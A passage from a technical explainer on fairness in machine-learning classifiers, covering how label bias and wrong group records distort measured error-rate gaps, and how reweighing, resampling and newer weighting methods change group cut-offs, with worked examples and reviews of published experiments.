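where *s* is the share of recorded positives that are truly positive. The measured FPR is a similar mixture. Errors that are not random can distort the rates in other ways. The table keeps the predictions of the worked example and changes only B's recorded labels.

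| B's recorded labels | Measured TPR in B | TPR gap | Measured FPR in B | FPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.033 | 0.283 |
| 40 qualified people, chosen at random, recorded as unqualified | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.076 | 0.240 |
| The 40 qualified people who score 0.40 recorded as unqualified | 0.667 | 0.183 | 0.029 | 0.287 |

Random label errors don't change the TPR gap, but they shrink the FPR gap. When errors are concentrated among borderline candidates, where a prejudiced manager has the most discretion, the measured TPR gap is less than half the true gap.

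Repairing a gap that exists only because of wrong labels can do harm. For example, a classifier might have a true TPR of 0.80 and a true FPR of 0.20 in both groups, but a manager has recorded a random half of B's 100 qualified members as unqualified. B now appears to have 350 unqualified members, of whom the classifier accepts 100, so B's measured FPR is 0.286 and the classifier looks too lenient towards B. Rejecting 30% of B's accepted members at random would equalise the measured FPRs, but it would cut B's true TPR from 0.80 to 0.56.

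An experiment with deliberately corrupted labels produced the same kind of error. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) studies classifiers that mark regions of a picture, and compares groups by how well the marked region overlaps the labelled one. On a set of face photographs, raising the corruption level from 50% to 75% reduced the measured gap from 11.4% to 10.0% but increased the gap against clean labels from 5.5% to 17.0%.

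Label bias also widens the true gap, because the classifier learns from the wrong labels. When Ceccon and colleagues changed 20% of women's positive labels in Adult's training data to negative, the TPR gap on unaltered test data rose from 0.08 to 0.21. Changing 80% raised it to 0.52. In COMPAS, the gap did not change significantly even when they changed every positive label in the disadvantaged group. The difference seems to depend on proxies (features that reveal group membership). Adult's other features predict sex very well, so a classifier can learn to treat women differently, whereas those in COMPAS predict race much less well.

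With 20% of positive labels changed, the TPR gap was smaller in six of the eight comparisons when the disadvantaged group was left out of training. Ceccon and colleagues conclude that adding records with badly checked labels can do more harm than good. That is plausible, but in five of those six comparisons the difference was smaller than its standard deviation.

### Checking the labels

The best way to check the labels is to obtain better ones for a sample. Reviewers who can't see a person's group can reassess old hiring decisions, and a hospital can compare spending with test results. The sample should include people with positive and negative labels from each group, since either kind of label may be wrong.

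Calculations on the existing data can help decide which records to review. *AIM* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) scores each record by comparing it with similar people in the other group. Suppose a lender rejected a woman but approved eight of the ten men with the same features. Each man's label gets a credibility equal to the share of similar men with the same label, which is 0.8 for the approved men and 0.2 for the rejected ones. The woman's bias score is the credibility-weighted share of the men who have the opposite label to hers, (8 × 0.8) / (8 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.2) = 0.94. A score this high justifies a review of her file but doesn't prove discrimination, because the lender may have known something relevant that the features omit.

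Ceccon and colleagues propose a dataset-wide warning sign of label bias. It is the average of two differences. The first is A's AUC minus B's. The second is the chance that a qualified member of A outscores an unqualified member of B, minus the chance that a qualified member of B outscores an unqualified member of A. They expect label bias against B to raise this average. In the worked example, the two cross-group chances are 0.95 and 0.64, and the average is 0.15 even though the labels are correct. Different base rates alone can raise it, so a high value is a reason to inspect the labels but doesn't prove they are biased.

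Favier and colleagues test whether a suspected bias could have produced the data. In one invented dataset, the share of men with a positive label is 0 for those with a bachelor's degree, 3/4 for those with a master's and 1 for those with a doctorate. The shares for women are 0, 1/2 and 2/3, which are two-thirds of men's at each level. This pattern could arise if equally educated men and women were equally qualified but someone had changed a third of women's positive labels to negative.

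The same data do not fit the explanation that men and women had equal base rates before the label bias. Every man with a doctorate has a positive label and every man with a bachelor's degree has a negative one, so random errors cannot have affected men's labels, and their true base rate is 0.71. Two-thirds of women with doctorates have positive labels, so at most a third of women's positive labels can have been lost, and women's true base rate is 0.41 or less. Tests like this can rule out an explanation but can't confirm one, because several kinds of bias may fit the same data.

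### Training a good classifier on biased data

Sometimes training can find the best classifier despite biased data. Blum and Stangl prove this for a simple model in which group B makes up a share *r* of the population. The best possible classifier accepts the same share of each group and is wrong at the same rate, *η*, for everyone. Bias then affects B's records in two steps:

1. Each truly positive record stays in the data with probability *β₊*, and each truly negative record with probability *β₋*.
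2. Each remaining positive label changes to negative with probability *ν*.

Suppose training picks the most accurate classifier on these biased data that satisfies equal opportunity. Blum and Stangl show that it picks the truly best classifier if

(1 − *r*)(1 − 2*η*) + *r*[(1 − *η*)*β₊*(1 − 2*ν*) − *ηβ₋*] > 0 and

(1 − *r*)(1 − 2*η*) + *r*[(1 − *η*)*β₋* − *ηβ₊*(1 − 2*ν*)] > 0.

The constraint works because the bias removes B's positive labels at random. Those that remain are still representative, so the best classifier still has equal TPRs on the biased data. Positive labels have become rare in B, so training without the constraint might reject everyone in B. The constraint would require rejecting everyone in A too, which would lower accuracy too much if A is large and its labels are not too noisy. If B is 40% of the population, *η* is 0.3 and no records are missing, the constraint works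 until about 71% of B's positive labels have changed. Beyond that point, the most accurate classifier that satisfies the constraint rejects everybody.

Equalized odds does not recover the best classifier under label bias, because the changed labels raise B's measured FPR and make that classifier appear to violate the criterion. Blum and Stangl also dismiss demographic parity, but Sharma and Deshpande later derived conditions under which it does recover the best classifier. They also proved that the two inequalities above are necessary as well as sufficient, and that equal opportunity still recovers the best classifier when the noise in the true labels varies from person to person.

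These constraints act during training, so they are in-processing methods. In Blum and Stangl's model, the pre-processing counterpart gives B's positive records more weight until B's weighted base rate equals A's. This recovers the best classifier when the data has only missing positives or only changed labels, but it can fail when the data has both missing records and changed labels. Suppose both groups have a true base rate of 25%, and B has 100 qualified and 300 unqualified members. If 200 of the unqualified are missing from the data and 50 of the qualified have negative labels, B's recorded base rate is 50 out of 200, which is still 25%. Reweighting therefore changes nothing, even though half of B's qualified members have the wrong label.

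Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, derive weights from a different assumption. They suppose that the true labels satisfy a chosen fairness criterion, and that the biased labels are as close to the true ones as a given amount of bias allows. For one group and demographic parity, its records then get these weights:

positive label: e^*λ* / (1 + e^*λ*); negative label: 1 / (1 + e^*λ*).

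The number *λ* sets the strength of the correction. At *λ* = 0 both weights are 0.5, and at *λ* = 1.1 they are about 0.75 and 0.25. The algorithm trains a classifier, measures how far it violates the criterion, adjusts *λ* and trains again. If the assumption holds and *λ* is right, training on the weighted records is equivalent to training on the true labels with a somewhat different mix of people.

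Jiang and Nachum tested the method on images of handwritten digits after changing 20% of the training labels to "2". Accuracy against the true labels was 88.2% without weights, 96.2% with them and 97.9% for a classifier trained on the true labels. But they had given the algorithm the correct share of 2s, 10%, and an employer doesn't know what share of past applicants from each group was truly qualified. On Adult, the weights reduced the violation of equal opportunity from 0.120 to 0.009, but they measured this against the recorded labels, so it isn't evidence that the method corrected any bias in them.

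All these results depend on knowing the form of the bias. *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias* (2023) reports that many leading fairness methods vary widely in performance when the training data contain both under-representation and label bias, and even those tests used simple, artificial errors.

### Which gap measures are more robust

An auditor who knows the likely direction of the label errors can trust some fairness measures more than others. Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, worked out the thresholds a firm would choose from biased data under each fairness criterion, then checked whether the criterion still held on correct data.

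| Error in the data | Criteria that still hold | Criteria that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified members of the disadvantaged group recorded as unqualified | Demographic parity, equal TPRs | Equal FPRs, equalized odds |
| Unqualified members of the advantaged group recorded as qualified | Demographic parity, equal FPRs | Equal TPRs, equalized odds |
| Features mismeasured in the disadvantaged group | Equal TPRs if the error spares qualified people; equal FPRs if it spares unqualified people | Otherwise, usually all of them |

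In an experiment with US credit scores, lowering black borrowers' recorded chances of repayment raised the true FPR gap of a classifier trained for equal FPRs from under 0.01 to 0.04. Results on the Adult and German Credit datasets also mostly matched the theory, although TPRs stayed equal on German Credit, contrary to the theory.

This robustness is limited, because a firm that enforces demographic parity or equal TPRs still sets its thresholds too high for both groups when qualified members of the disadvantaged group have wrong labels. The result also assumes that the same fraction of positive labels is wrong at every score. If the errors fall on borderline candidates, as in the last row of the earlier table, the measured TPR gap is also misleading.

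### Missing or wrong group records

Mistakes in the group column usually make a gap look smaller because they mix the groups. Suppose the data in the worked example list the wrong group for a random 10% of qualified people in both A and B. The 280 people listed as qualified members of A would include 10 from B, and the 120 listed under B would include 30 from A. The measured TPRs would be 0.834 and 0.513, so the gap would appear to be 0.32 instead of 0.45. A repair computed from these records would also apply the wrong weights or label changes to the people listed in the wrong group.

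When group membership is missing, an auditor can calculate the range of possible gaps. Suppose 30 of the 400 qualified people have no recorded group, and the classifier accepts 21 of them. In fact 20 of the 30 are from A and 10 are from B, but the auditor doesn't know this. The gap is largest if all 21 accepted people belong to A and the 9 rejected people belong to B, and smallest if the 21 belong to B and the 9 belong to A. The true gap must therefore lie between 0.31 and 0.50. Dropping the 30 people is safe only if group membership is missing at random.

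Some methods don't need group records. Yu and colleagues describe one that clusters people with similar features and balances the labels within each cluster. However, the clusters may not correspond to sex or race, so balancing them may leave the gap between protected groups unchanged. For an audit, it is better to ask a sample of people which group they belong to.

### Matching repairs to causes

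A gap can have several causes at once. It makes sense to check the labels and group records first, because every other check depends on them.

| Cause | Evidence for it | Repairs that address it |
|---|---|---|
| Different base rates under one threshold | Scores are calibrated in each group, and the gap shrinks when B's scores are adjusted to A's base rate | Reweighing or resampling to equalise base rates, if the labels are sound; a different threshold |
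| Less predictive or mismeasured features | Lower AUC in one group, or disagreement with a second measurement | Better features or corrected measurements; transforming features may reduce a known distortion but cannot add missing information |
| Too few records | The gap widens when the classifier trains on fewer of the group's records | More real records; resampling or synthetic records as a substitute |
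| Selective collection | Group-label cells differ from outside counts, or labels are missing for rejected people | Weights based on each record's chance of inclusion, if known; labels for a random sample of rejected people |
| Label bias | Blind review or a second measure contradicts the recorded labels | Corrected labels; relabelling or label-bias weights if the form of the bias is known; a new measurement against checked labels |
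| Missing or wrong group records | Recorded groups are blank or disagree with people's own answers | Corrected group records before any other repair |

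## Reweighing training records

If a gap comes from different base rates and the labels are sound, an auditor can often narrow it by weighting the training records, without changing any labels or features. Training minimizes total loss, where a record's loss measures how far its score is from its label. A weight multiplies that loss, so a record with a weight of 2 influences training as much as two identical copies, and one with a weight of 0.5 counts half as much as usual. The finished classifier scores new people without using these weights.

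### The Kamiran–Calders weights

The best-known weights come from Kamiran and Calders (2012), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*. They compare the size of each group-label cell, meaning all the records with the same group and label, with the size it would have if group and label were independent:

weight = (share of records in the group × share of records with the label) / share of records in the cell.

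In the worked example, 60% of the people are in group A and 40% of all labels are positive. If group and label were independent, 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of the people, or 240, would be in A with a positive label. There are actually 300 such people, so each gets a weight of 240/300 = 0.8.

| Group-label cell | Records | Expected under independence | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, positive | 300 | 240 | 0.8 |
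| A, negative | 300 | 360 | 1.2 |
| B, positive | 100 | 160 | 1.6 |
| B, negative | 300 | 240 | 0.8 |

The weighted totals are still 600 for A, 400 for B and 400 for positive labels. Only the base rates change, from 0.50 in A and 0.25 in B to 0.40 in both.

These weights make label and group independent in the training data, which aims at demographic parity rather than equalized odds. Kamiran and Calders define discrimination as the difference between two groups' shares of positive predictions. They tested their methods on that difference and on accuracy, so their results are not evidence about gaps in true-positive or false-positive rates.

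The weights do not guarantee demographic parity either. If the features identify every qualified person exactly, training without weights can produce the flawless classifier described earlier, which accepts half of A and a quarter of B. Its loss is still zero after reweighing, so training does not change it and the selection rates stay unequal.

Software documentation and surveys can mislead people about this aim. An older edition of the AIF360 documentation says that the method weights records "to ensure fairness before classification", without naming a criterion. Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *BiMi Sheets*, reviewed the online documentation of 20 fairness methods and found that the documentation for this one neither defined fairness nor mentioned guarantees. Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2023), in *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems*,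 list equal opportunity as the measure Kamiran and Calders used, which contradicts the original paper.

### Why weights act like separate thresholds

A flexible model with enough data learns the share of positive labels among people with the same features and group. If the records have weights, it learns the weighted share instead, so

new odds = (positive weight / negative weight) × original odds.

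For example, 200 of the 250 people in A who score 0.80 are qualified, so the odds are 4 to 1. After weighting, the 250 people count as 160 positives and 60 negatives, so the odds fall to 2.67 to 1 and the score to 0.73. Weighting multiplies the odds by 0.8/1.2 = 2/3 for everyone in A and by 1.6/0.8 = 2 for everyone in B.

| Group | Original score | Score after reweighing | Prediction at threshold 0.5 |
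|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.73 | positive |
| A | 0.55 | 0.45 | negative |
| A | 0.18 | 0.13 | negative |
| B | 0.80 | 0.89 | positive |
| B | 0.40 | 0.57 | positive |
| B | 0.08 | 0.15 | negative |

A new score reaches 0.5 when the new odds reach 1. The original odds must then be at least 1.5 in A and 0.5 in B, which correspond to original scores of 0.6 and 0.333. In general,

cut-off on the original score = negative weight / (positive weight + negative weight).

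Reweighing the data and keeping the threshold at 0.5 therefore has the same effect as leaving the data alone and using thresholds of 0.6 for A and 0.333 for B.

In A, the TPR falls from 0.85 to 0.667 and the FPR from 0.317 to 0.167. In B, the TPR rises from 0.40 to 0.80 and the FPR from 0.033 to 0.233. Overall accuracy drops from 0.79 to 0.76. The classifier now accepts 41.7% of A and 37.5% of B, which is close to demographic parity, but the error-rate gaps (A minus B) have changed sign, to −0.133 for TPR and −0.067 for FPR. A qualified member of A is now more likely to be rejected than a qualified member of B (0.333 against 0.20). *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) also reports more missed cases in the group with the higher base rate.

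The multiplier is the same for everyone in a group, so it does not change the order of scores within the group or the group's AUC. The weights therefore cannot compensate for features that predict less well for one group. They also make the scores miscalibrated, since only 40 of the 100 members of B whose score rises to 0.57 are qualified. A lender that also uses scores to set interest rates should first divide the odds by the multiplier, or use the original model for that purpose.

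### What happens without a group column

The cut-offs of 0.6 and 0.333 require a model that can distinguish A from B. Kamiran and Calders rejected separate cut-offs for each group because they wanted a classifier that predicts without using group membership, partly since an organisation may be legally accountable for decisions that use it. But a reweighed model that includes group membership as a feature effectively applies separate cut-offs.

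Without that column, weights can separate the groups only to the extent that other features indicate group membership. Suppose the only input to the model in the worked example is whether a person is in the high, middle or low score band of their group. The middle band holds 100 people from A, 55 of them qualified, and 100 from B, 40 of them qualified. An unweighted model gives all 200 a score of 0.475 and rejects them. The Kamiran–Calders weights raise the score to 0.514, so the model accepts all 200. The TPR gap falls from 0.267 to 0.05, but only because everyone in the band, from both groups, is now accepted.

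On the Adult data, Kamiran and Calders found very similar results whether or not the classifier could use sex when making predictions. This may not hold on COMPAS, where the other features indicate group membership much less clearly than in Adult.

Logistic regression with a group column can reproduce the separate cut-offs exactly if it describes the data well. By changing only its constant term and group coefficient, it can add the logarithm of the multiplier to each person's log-odds, which is −0.41 in A and +0.69 in B. If the model describes the data badly, the weights will change its other coefficients too, because errors on heavily weighted records now count more in training. The formula for the cut-offs is then only a rough guide.

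### Models that ignore weights

For training programs that do not accept weights, Kamiran and Calders suggest sampling records in the proportions the weights would give. Even when a model accepts weights, they may have little effect on it.

Reweighing can have almost no effect on a large neural network that fits all the training data. Such a network can score nearly every positive record close to 1 and nearly every negative record close to 0. The loss on each of these records is then almost zero, so multiplying it by 0.8 or 1.6 makes no practical difference. The formula for the new odds assumes that some people with the same features have different labels, so the model has to give them an intermediate score. With hundreds of features, almost every record is unique, and a large network can memorise the labels instead.

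A decision tree that keeps splitting until every branch contains a single label has the same problem. Weights may change the order of the splits, but they cannot change the share of positives in a branch that contains only positives. Limiting the tree's depth restores some of the weights' influence, as does stopping a network's training early or penalising large parameters. A training loss near zero is a sign that the weights may have little effect.

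Nearest-neighbour classifiers find the training records most similar to a new person and take a vote among their labels, usually ignoring the weights. With a single neighbour, the classifier copies that record's label whatever its weight. With several neighbours, the weights matter only if the software counts each vote by its weight. Suppose the five nearest records are all from group B, and two have positive labels and three have negative ones. A plain vote gives a negative prediction. If each positive record has a weight of 1.6 and each negative record has a weight of 0.8, a weighted vote gives a positive prediction, by 3.2 to 2.4.

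### FairBalance and its two propositions

Yu and colleagues designed FairBalance specifically for equalized odds. They start from a property of logistic regression. At the best fit, the derivative of the loss with respect to the constant term is zero, which means that the weighted errors cancel:

sum over all records of weight × (score − label) = 0.

They then assume that this holds within each group. Take a group with *n₊* positive records of weight *w₊* and *n₋* negative records of weight *w₋*. As before, let *c₁* be the average score of its qualified members and *c₀* that of its unqualified members. The errors cancel if

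*w₊n₊*(1 − *c₁*) = *w₋n₋c₀*, so (*w₊n₊*)/(*w₋n₋*) = *c₀*/(1 − *c₁*).

Their first proposition is that equalized odds in average scores requires equal weighted base rates across groups. If every group has the same *c₁* and the same *c₀*, the right-hand side is the same for every group, so the weighted ratio of positives to negatives must be too. Kamiran–Calders weights also meet this condition, with a ratio of 240 to 360 in A and 160 to 240 in B, although they were designed for a different purpose.

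The second proposition sets the ratio to 1, which gives the positives and negatives in each group equal total weight. Then *c₁* + *c₀* = 1 in every group, so the signed average of the two gaps is zero. The two gaps can still be large and opposite in sign, as in the earlier example.

Both propositions concern average scores on the training data. The condition isn't necessary at a single threshold, because the calibrated scores constructed earlier had zero gaps at 0.5 despite different base rates and no weights.

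Yu and colleagues assume that training and test labels follow the same distribution and that the data in each group are independent. They use the second assumption to split the sum of errors by group. An earlier version of the paper required the labels to be correct, and they warn that FairBalance cannot prevent unfairness that comes from unfair labels.

With two groups, if a logistic regression has a group column and no penalty on its coefficients, its errors sum to zero within each group, because the derivative of the loss with respect to that column's coefficient must also be zero. With separate columns for sex and race, the errors sum to zero for women and for black people, but not necessarily for black women. A repair meant for combinations of characteristics therefore works better if each combination has its own column.

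### The FairBalance weights

The weights themselves are simple:

weight = number of records in the group / number of records in the cell.

In the worked example, this gives weights of 600/300 = 2 for A's positives and A's negatives, 400/100 = 4 for B's positives, and 400/300 = 1.33 for B's negatives. The odds of a positive label stay the same for A's members and triple for B's. The cut-offs on the original scores are therefore 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B, which are the groups' base rates. With FairBalance, each group's cut-off equals its base rate in general when the model is flexible and the threshold is 0.5.

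| Weights | Cut-off, A / B | TPR, A / B | FPR, A / B | Selected, A / B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.85 / 0.40 | 0.317 / 0.033 | 58.3% / 12.5% | 0.79 |
| Kamiran–Calders | 0.6 / 0.333 | 0.667 / 0.80 | 0.167 / 0.233 | 41.7% / 37.5% | 0.76 |
| FairBalance | 0.5 / 0.25 | 0.85 / 0.80 | 0.317 / 0.233 | 58.3% / 37.5% | 0.77 |

FairBalance triples the odds in B, as the earlier diagnostic adjustment did, and leaves the same TPR gap of 0.05 and FPR gap of 0.083. Measured in average scores, the TPR gap is −0.016 and the FPR gap is +0.016, so they sum to zero, as the second proposition predicts.

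The weights explain only part of the improvement, because lowering the threshold to 0.4 for everyone, without any weights, gives exactly the same predictions. The predictions match because nobody in A scores between 0.4 and 0.5. With more varied scores, the two methods would usually give different predictions, but changing the threshold is easy to try and makes a useful comparison.

The two sets of weights are also more alike than they look in the table. With a flexible model, they produce predicted odds that differ only by a multiplier that is the same for everybody. A FairBalance model with its threshold set to 1 minus the overall base rate therefore makes the same predictions as a Kamiran–Calders model at 0.5. If the base rate is 0.4, for example, the matching FairBalance threshold is 0.6. When one set of weights beats the other in an experiment that fixes the threshold at 0.5, much of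 the difference may come from the choice of threshold.

Reweighing can change the total weight of the training records. The FairBalance weights in the example add up to 2,000 for 1,000 people. If training penalises large coefficients, doubling every weight weakens the effect of that penalty, so rescaling the weights to an average of 1 is safer.

Small cells are the more serious problem. The effective sample size, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights), is a common measure of how much information weighted data contain. FairBalance reduces the effective size of B's 400 records to 300. If only five of the 400 had positive labels, each of the five would get a weight of 80 and the effective size would be about 20. The fitted model would then depend heavily on which five positive cases happened to be in the data.

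### Results on eight datasets

Yu and colleagues compared six treatments on eight datasets, using logistic regression at a threshold of 0.5. They split each dataset at random 30 times, training on 70% of the records and testing on the rest. The treatments were:

- no repair;
- Kamiran–Calders weights;
- Fair-SMOTE, which adds synthetic records until all cells are the same size;
- Fair-SMOTE-Situation, which then removes records whose predictions change when the group value does;
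- FairBalance;
- FairBalanceVariant, which uses 1 / cell size as the weight, so that every group counts equally.

They formed four groups by sex and race for Adult and COMPAS. The table gives median results on the test data. Both gap measures are Yu and colleagues' range-based versions for several groups, described earlier. In their COMPAS tests, a positive label means no new offence.

| Treatment | Adult: accuracy | Adult: TPR gap | Adult: average odds difference | COMPAS: accuracy | COMPAS: TPR gap | COMPAS: average odds difference |
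|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Kamiran–Calders | 0.84 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Fair-SMOTE | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Fair-SMOTE-Situation | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| FairBalance | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| FairBalanceVariant | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

On COMPAS, both sets of weights cut the gaps sharply and hardly changed accuracy. On Adult, FairBalance more than halved the TPR gap but lowered accuracy by four percentage points, while the Kamiran–Calders weights barely narrowed the gap. The gap is the difference between the highest and lowest TPR, so it doesn't show which group has the lowest, and that group may have changed. In the worked example, the same weights reversed the gap.

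The paper does not report the FPR gap separately, but we can estimate its limits from the other two measures. If we treat the medians as coming from one split, the COMPAS FPR gap clearly shrank, from at least 0.39 without a repair to at most 0.17 with FairBalance. For Adult, the gap was at least 0.09 before and at most 0.14 after, so we can't tell whether it shrank.

Neither method was better on every dataset. On Bank Marketing, FairBalance reduced the TPR gap from 0.13 to 0.07 but lowered accuracy from 0.90 to 0.84, while the Kamiran–Calders weights reduced the gap to 0.09 with no loss of accuracy. On German Credit, the Kamiran–Calders weights reduced the gap from 0.25 to 0.12, while FairBalance reduced it only to 0.21. On three small datasets about heart disease and school grades, with 297 to 649 records, the starting gaps were 0.11 or less and the weights changed them little.

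Yu and colleagues recommend FairBalance because it ranked in the top tier on all eight datasets for average odds difference in average scores, but its weights are designed to make that quantity zero. For the TPR gap in average scores, the Kamiran–Calders weights ranked in the top tier on six datasets, Fair-SMOTE on five and FairBalance on four. Fair-SMOTE was also far slower, taking 143 seconds to train on Adult compared with 1.2 seconds for either set of weights.

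Yu and colleagues also tested two methods that only remove records. Fairway trains a separate model for each group and drops the records on which the models disagree. FairSituation drops the records whose prediction changes with the group value. On Adult, they left TPR gaps of 0.18 and 0.19, compared with 0.19 without a repair. On COMPAS, the gaps were 0.18 and 0.21, compared with 0.23. Combining either method with FairBalance did not improve the COMPAS results, and adding Fairway raised the TPR gap from 0.07 to 0.12.

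A further test shows that deep networks do not always ignore weights. The test used 5,500 face photographs and VGG-16, an image network pre-trained on a large photo collection, to predict whether people had given a photograph an average beauty rating above 3 out of 5. Over ten runs, FairBalance lowered the median TPR gap from 0.14 to 0.09 and the average odds difference from 0.11 to 0.05, with accuracy unchanged at 0.89. The Kamiran–Calders weights lowered these two measures to 0.13 and 0.08.

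### Why a gap grew on the Default data

On the Taiwanese credit card data, balancing the labels made the classifier worse by most measures that matter to a lender. In this dataset, a positive label means the customer did not default.

| Treatment | Accuracy | TPR gap in average scores | TPR gap at threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Kamiran–Calders | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
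| Fair-SMOTE | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| FairBalance | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| FairBalanceVariant | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.16 |

FairBalance reduced the gap in average scores from 0.08 to 0.02, as its theory predicts, but the gap at the threshold rose from 0.04 to 0.17. Yu and colleagues do not explain this increase, which probably results from the shift in cut-offs.

About 78% of these customers did not default, so most original scores are well above 0.5. An unweighted classifier accepts most customers in every group, and the TPRs are all close to 1, so they cannot differ much. FairBalance raises the cut-off on the original scores to each group's base rate, near 0.78. Many customers score close to that level, so even when the groups' average scores match, small differences between their score distributions can lead to quite different shares of customers above the cut-off. The higher cut-off also rejects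 many customers who would have paid, which explains the fall in accuracy.

The other rows of the table support this explanation. All three treatments that balance positive and negative labels one to one have a gap of 0.16 or 0.17. The Kamiran–Calders weights keep the overall ratio of labels at about 78 to 22, so their cut-offs stay near 0.5. They have neither the larger gap nor the loss of accuracy. FairBalance's gap was also 0.17 on the training data, so overfitting is not the cause.

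A lender could therefore keep the FairBalance model and choose a new threshold. With an overall base rate of 0.78, a threshold of about 0.22 should give roughly the same predictions as the Kamiran–Calders model at 0.5. The match is approximate for logistic regression, so the lender would still have to measure the gaps at the new threshold.

### Newer weighting methods

Both earlier methods calculate their weights from cell counts alone. Two methods from 2025 use the behaviour of trained models instead.

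Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *IFFair*, give individual records their own weights. They first train an ordinary model and then estimate, without retraining, how removing each record would change the loss of each group. The estimated effect of removing record *z* on group *a* is

*I*ₐ(*z*) = sum over records *j* in group *a* of *gⱼ*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g_z*,

where *g* is the gradient of a record's loss, meaning its rate of change with respect to each model parameter, and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. A negative value means that removing the record would lower the group's loss.

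The simpler version, IFFair-Uniform, selects records whose removal would help the disadvantaged group and hurt the advantaged one. It lowers their weights to a single value between 0 and 1, chosen to narrow several fairness gaps while keeping performance loss within a set limit. IFFair-Diverse selects records whose removal would help the disadvantaged group more than the advantaged one and gives each its own weight. It removes as little total weight as possible while meeting targets for fairness and performance. In both versions, a record with a weight of 0 is excluded from training.

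Yang and colleagues tested IFFair-Uniform and IFFair-Diverse with logistic regression on seven datasets, using four fairness measures. IFFair-Uniform at least halved the gap in 17 of the 28 combinations of dataset and measure, and IFFair-Diverse did so in 19. Two of the measures, the absolute average odds difference and the FPR gap, concern TPR or FPR. The paper calls the FPR gap "equality of opportunity", although Hardt and colleagues use that term for equal TPRs. The paper describes the gains as free of conflict between criteria. This is compatible with the impossibility results described earlier, because a method can narrow several large gaps at once even when it cannot close them all.

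These weights are less portable than cell-based ones because they come from the gradients of one trained model. An organisation that releases data for others to use cannot assume the weights will suit another algorithm.

*Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (Saini, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) keeps one weight per group-label cell but uses a genetic algorithm to search for good values. The algorithm starts with 20 random sets of weights between 0 and 2. It trains models with each set, favours sets that no other set is better than on both performance and fairness, and combines and alters these to produce 20 new ones. Over 50 rounds it tries about 1,000 sets, which requires training about 10,000 models because each set is tested with ten-fold cross-validation.

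They compared evolved, Kamiran–Calders and equal weights on 11 datasets, using random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. When the goals were accuracy and demographic parity, the evolved weights did significantly better than both alternatives on 10 datasets. When a measure of unequal false-negative rates replaced demographic parity, the evolved weights did so on two. With AUC in place of accuracy, they did so on seven datasets for demographic parity and five for the false-negative measure.

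The same experiment provides little evidence that the Kamiran–Calders weights reduce TPR gaps. Saini and colleagues scored each method from 0 to 1 on the range of trade-offs it offered between performance and fairness. For false negatives, the scores for the Kamiran–Calders weights and equal weights differed by only 0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.094 to 0.103. The interval is wide enough to include a useful benefit, and the score combines fairness with performance, so the gap itself may have changed. The model may also matter, because random forests often use trees deep enough to fit nearly every training record, which would reduce the weights' effect.

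The evolved weights scored 0.125 higher than equal weights on false negatives, with an interval from 0.021 to 0.226, but the comparison favours them. Each method produced 1,000 models per split and was scored on the best trade-offs among those models on the test data. The evolved models differed in their weights, while the other two methods' models differed only in their random starting points. A more varied set of models is more likely to include one that happens to do well on a particular test set, so an organisation that must choose one model in advance should expect a smaller benefit.

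## Resampling and adding synthetic records

If a training program ignores weights, developers can make the correction by changing the number of records instead. Resampling copies records in some group-label cells and drops records from others until each cell reaches a target size. Synthetic methods add generated records, rather than copies, to the cells that need to grow. With either approach, each group's cut-off depends largely on the relative sizes of the cells.

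### Uniform and preferential sampling

Kamiran and Calders resample each combination of group and label to the size their weights would give it. In the worked example, the targets are 240 positive and 360 negative records in group A, and 160 positive and 240 negative records in group B.

Uniform sampling gives every record in a cell the same chance of selection. On average, a flexible model then learns the same scores as it would from weighted records. But random selection adds noise, and Kamiran and Calders draw with replacement, so some records are repeated and others are never drawn. Drawing 160 times from B's 100 qualified members leaves out about 20 of them, and in total about 380 of the 1,000 people are missing from the training data. Keeping one copy of every record in a cell that needs to grow, and drawing only the extra copies at random, avoids much of this loss.

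Preferential sampling uses scores to choose the records. It trains a ranking model on the original data, then copies or drops the positive records with the lowest scores and the negative records with the highest. Kamiran and Calders regard these as the borderline cases, where they expect discrimination to have had the most influence. In the worked example, the method makes four changes:

- It drops 60 qualified members of A: all 45 who score 0.18 and 15 who score 0.55.
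- It copies 60 unqualified members of A: all 50 who score 0.80 and 10 who score 0.55.
- It copies 60 qualified members of B: all 20 who score 0.08 and all 40 who score 0.40.
- It drops 60 unqualified members of B: all 10 who score 0.80 and 50 who score 0.40.

| Group | Original score | Score after uniform sampling | Score after preferential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| A | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
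| A | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

At a threshold of 0.5, both methods give the same predictions. At 0.7, preferential sampling makes the classifier reject everyone in A and accept 150 people in B. The classifier ranks members of B with a 40% chance of being qualified above members of A with an 80% chance. Uniform sampling changes the odds of everyone in a group by the same factor, but preferential sampling removes records that contradict the ranking model. For example, it deletes the records of all qualified people in A who scored 0.18. Deleting them may make sense if their labels came from favouritism, but here the labels are correct.

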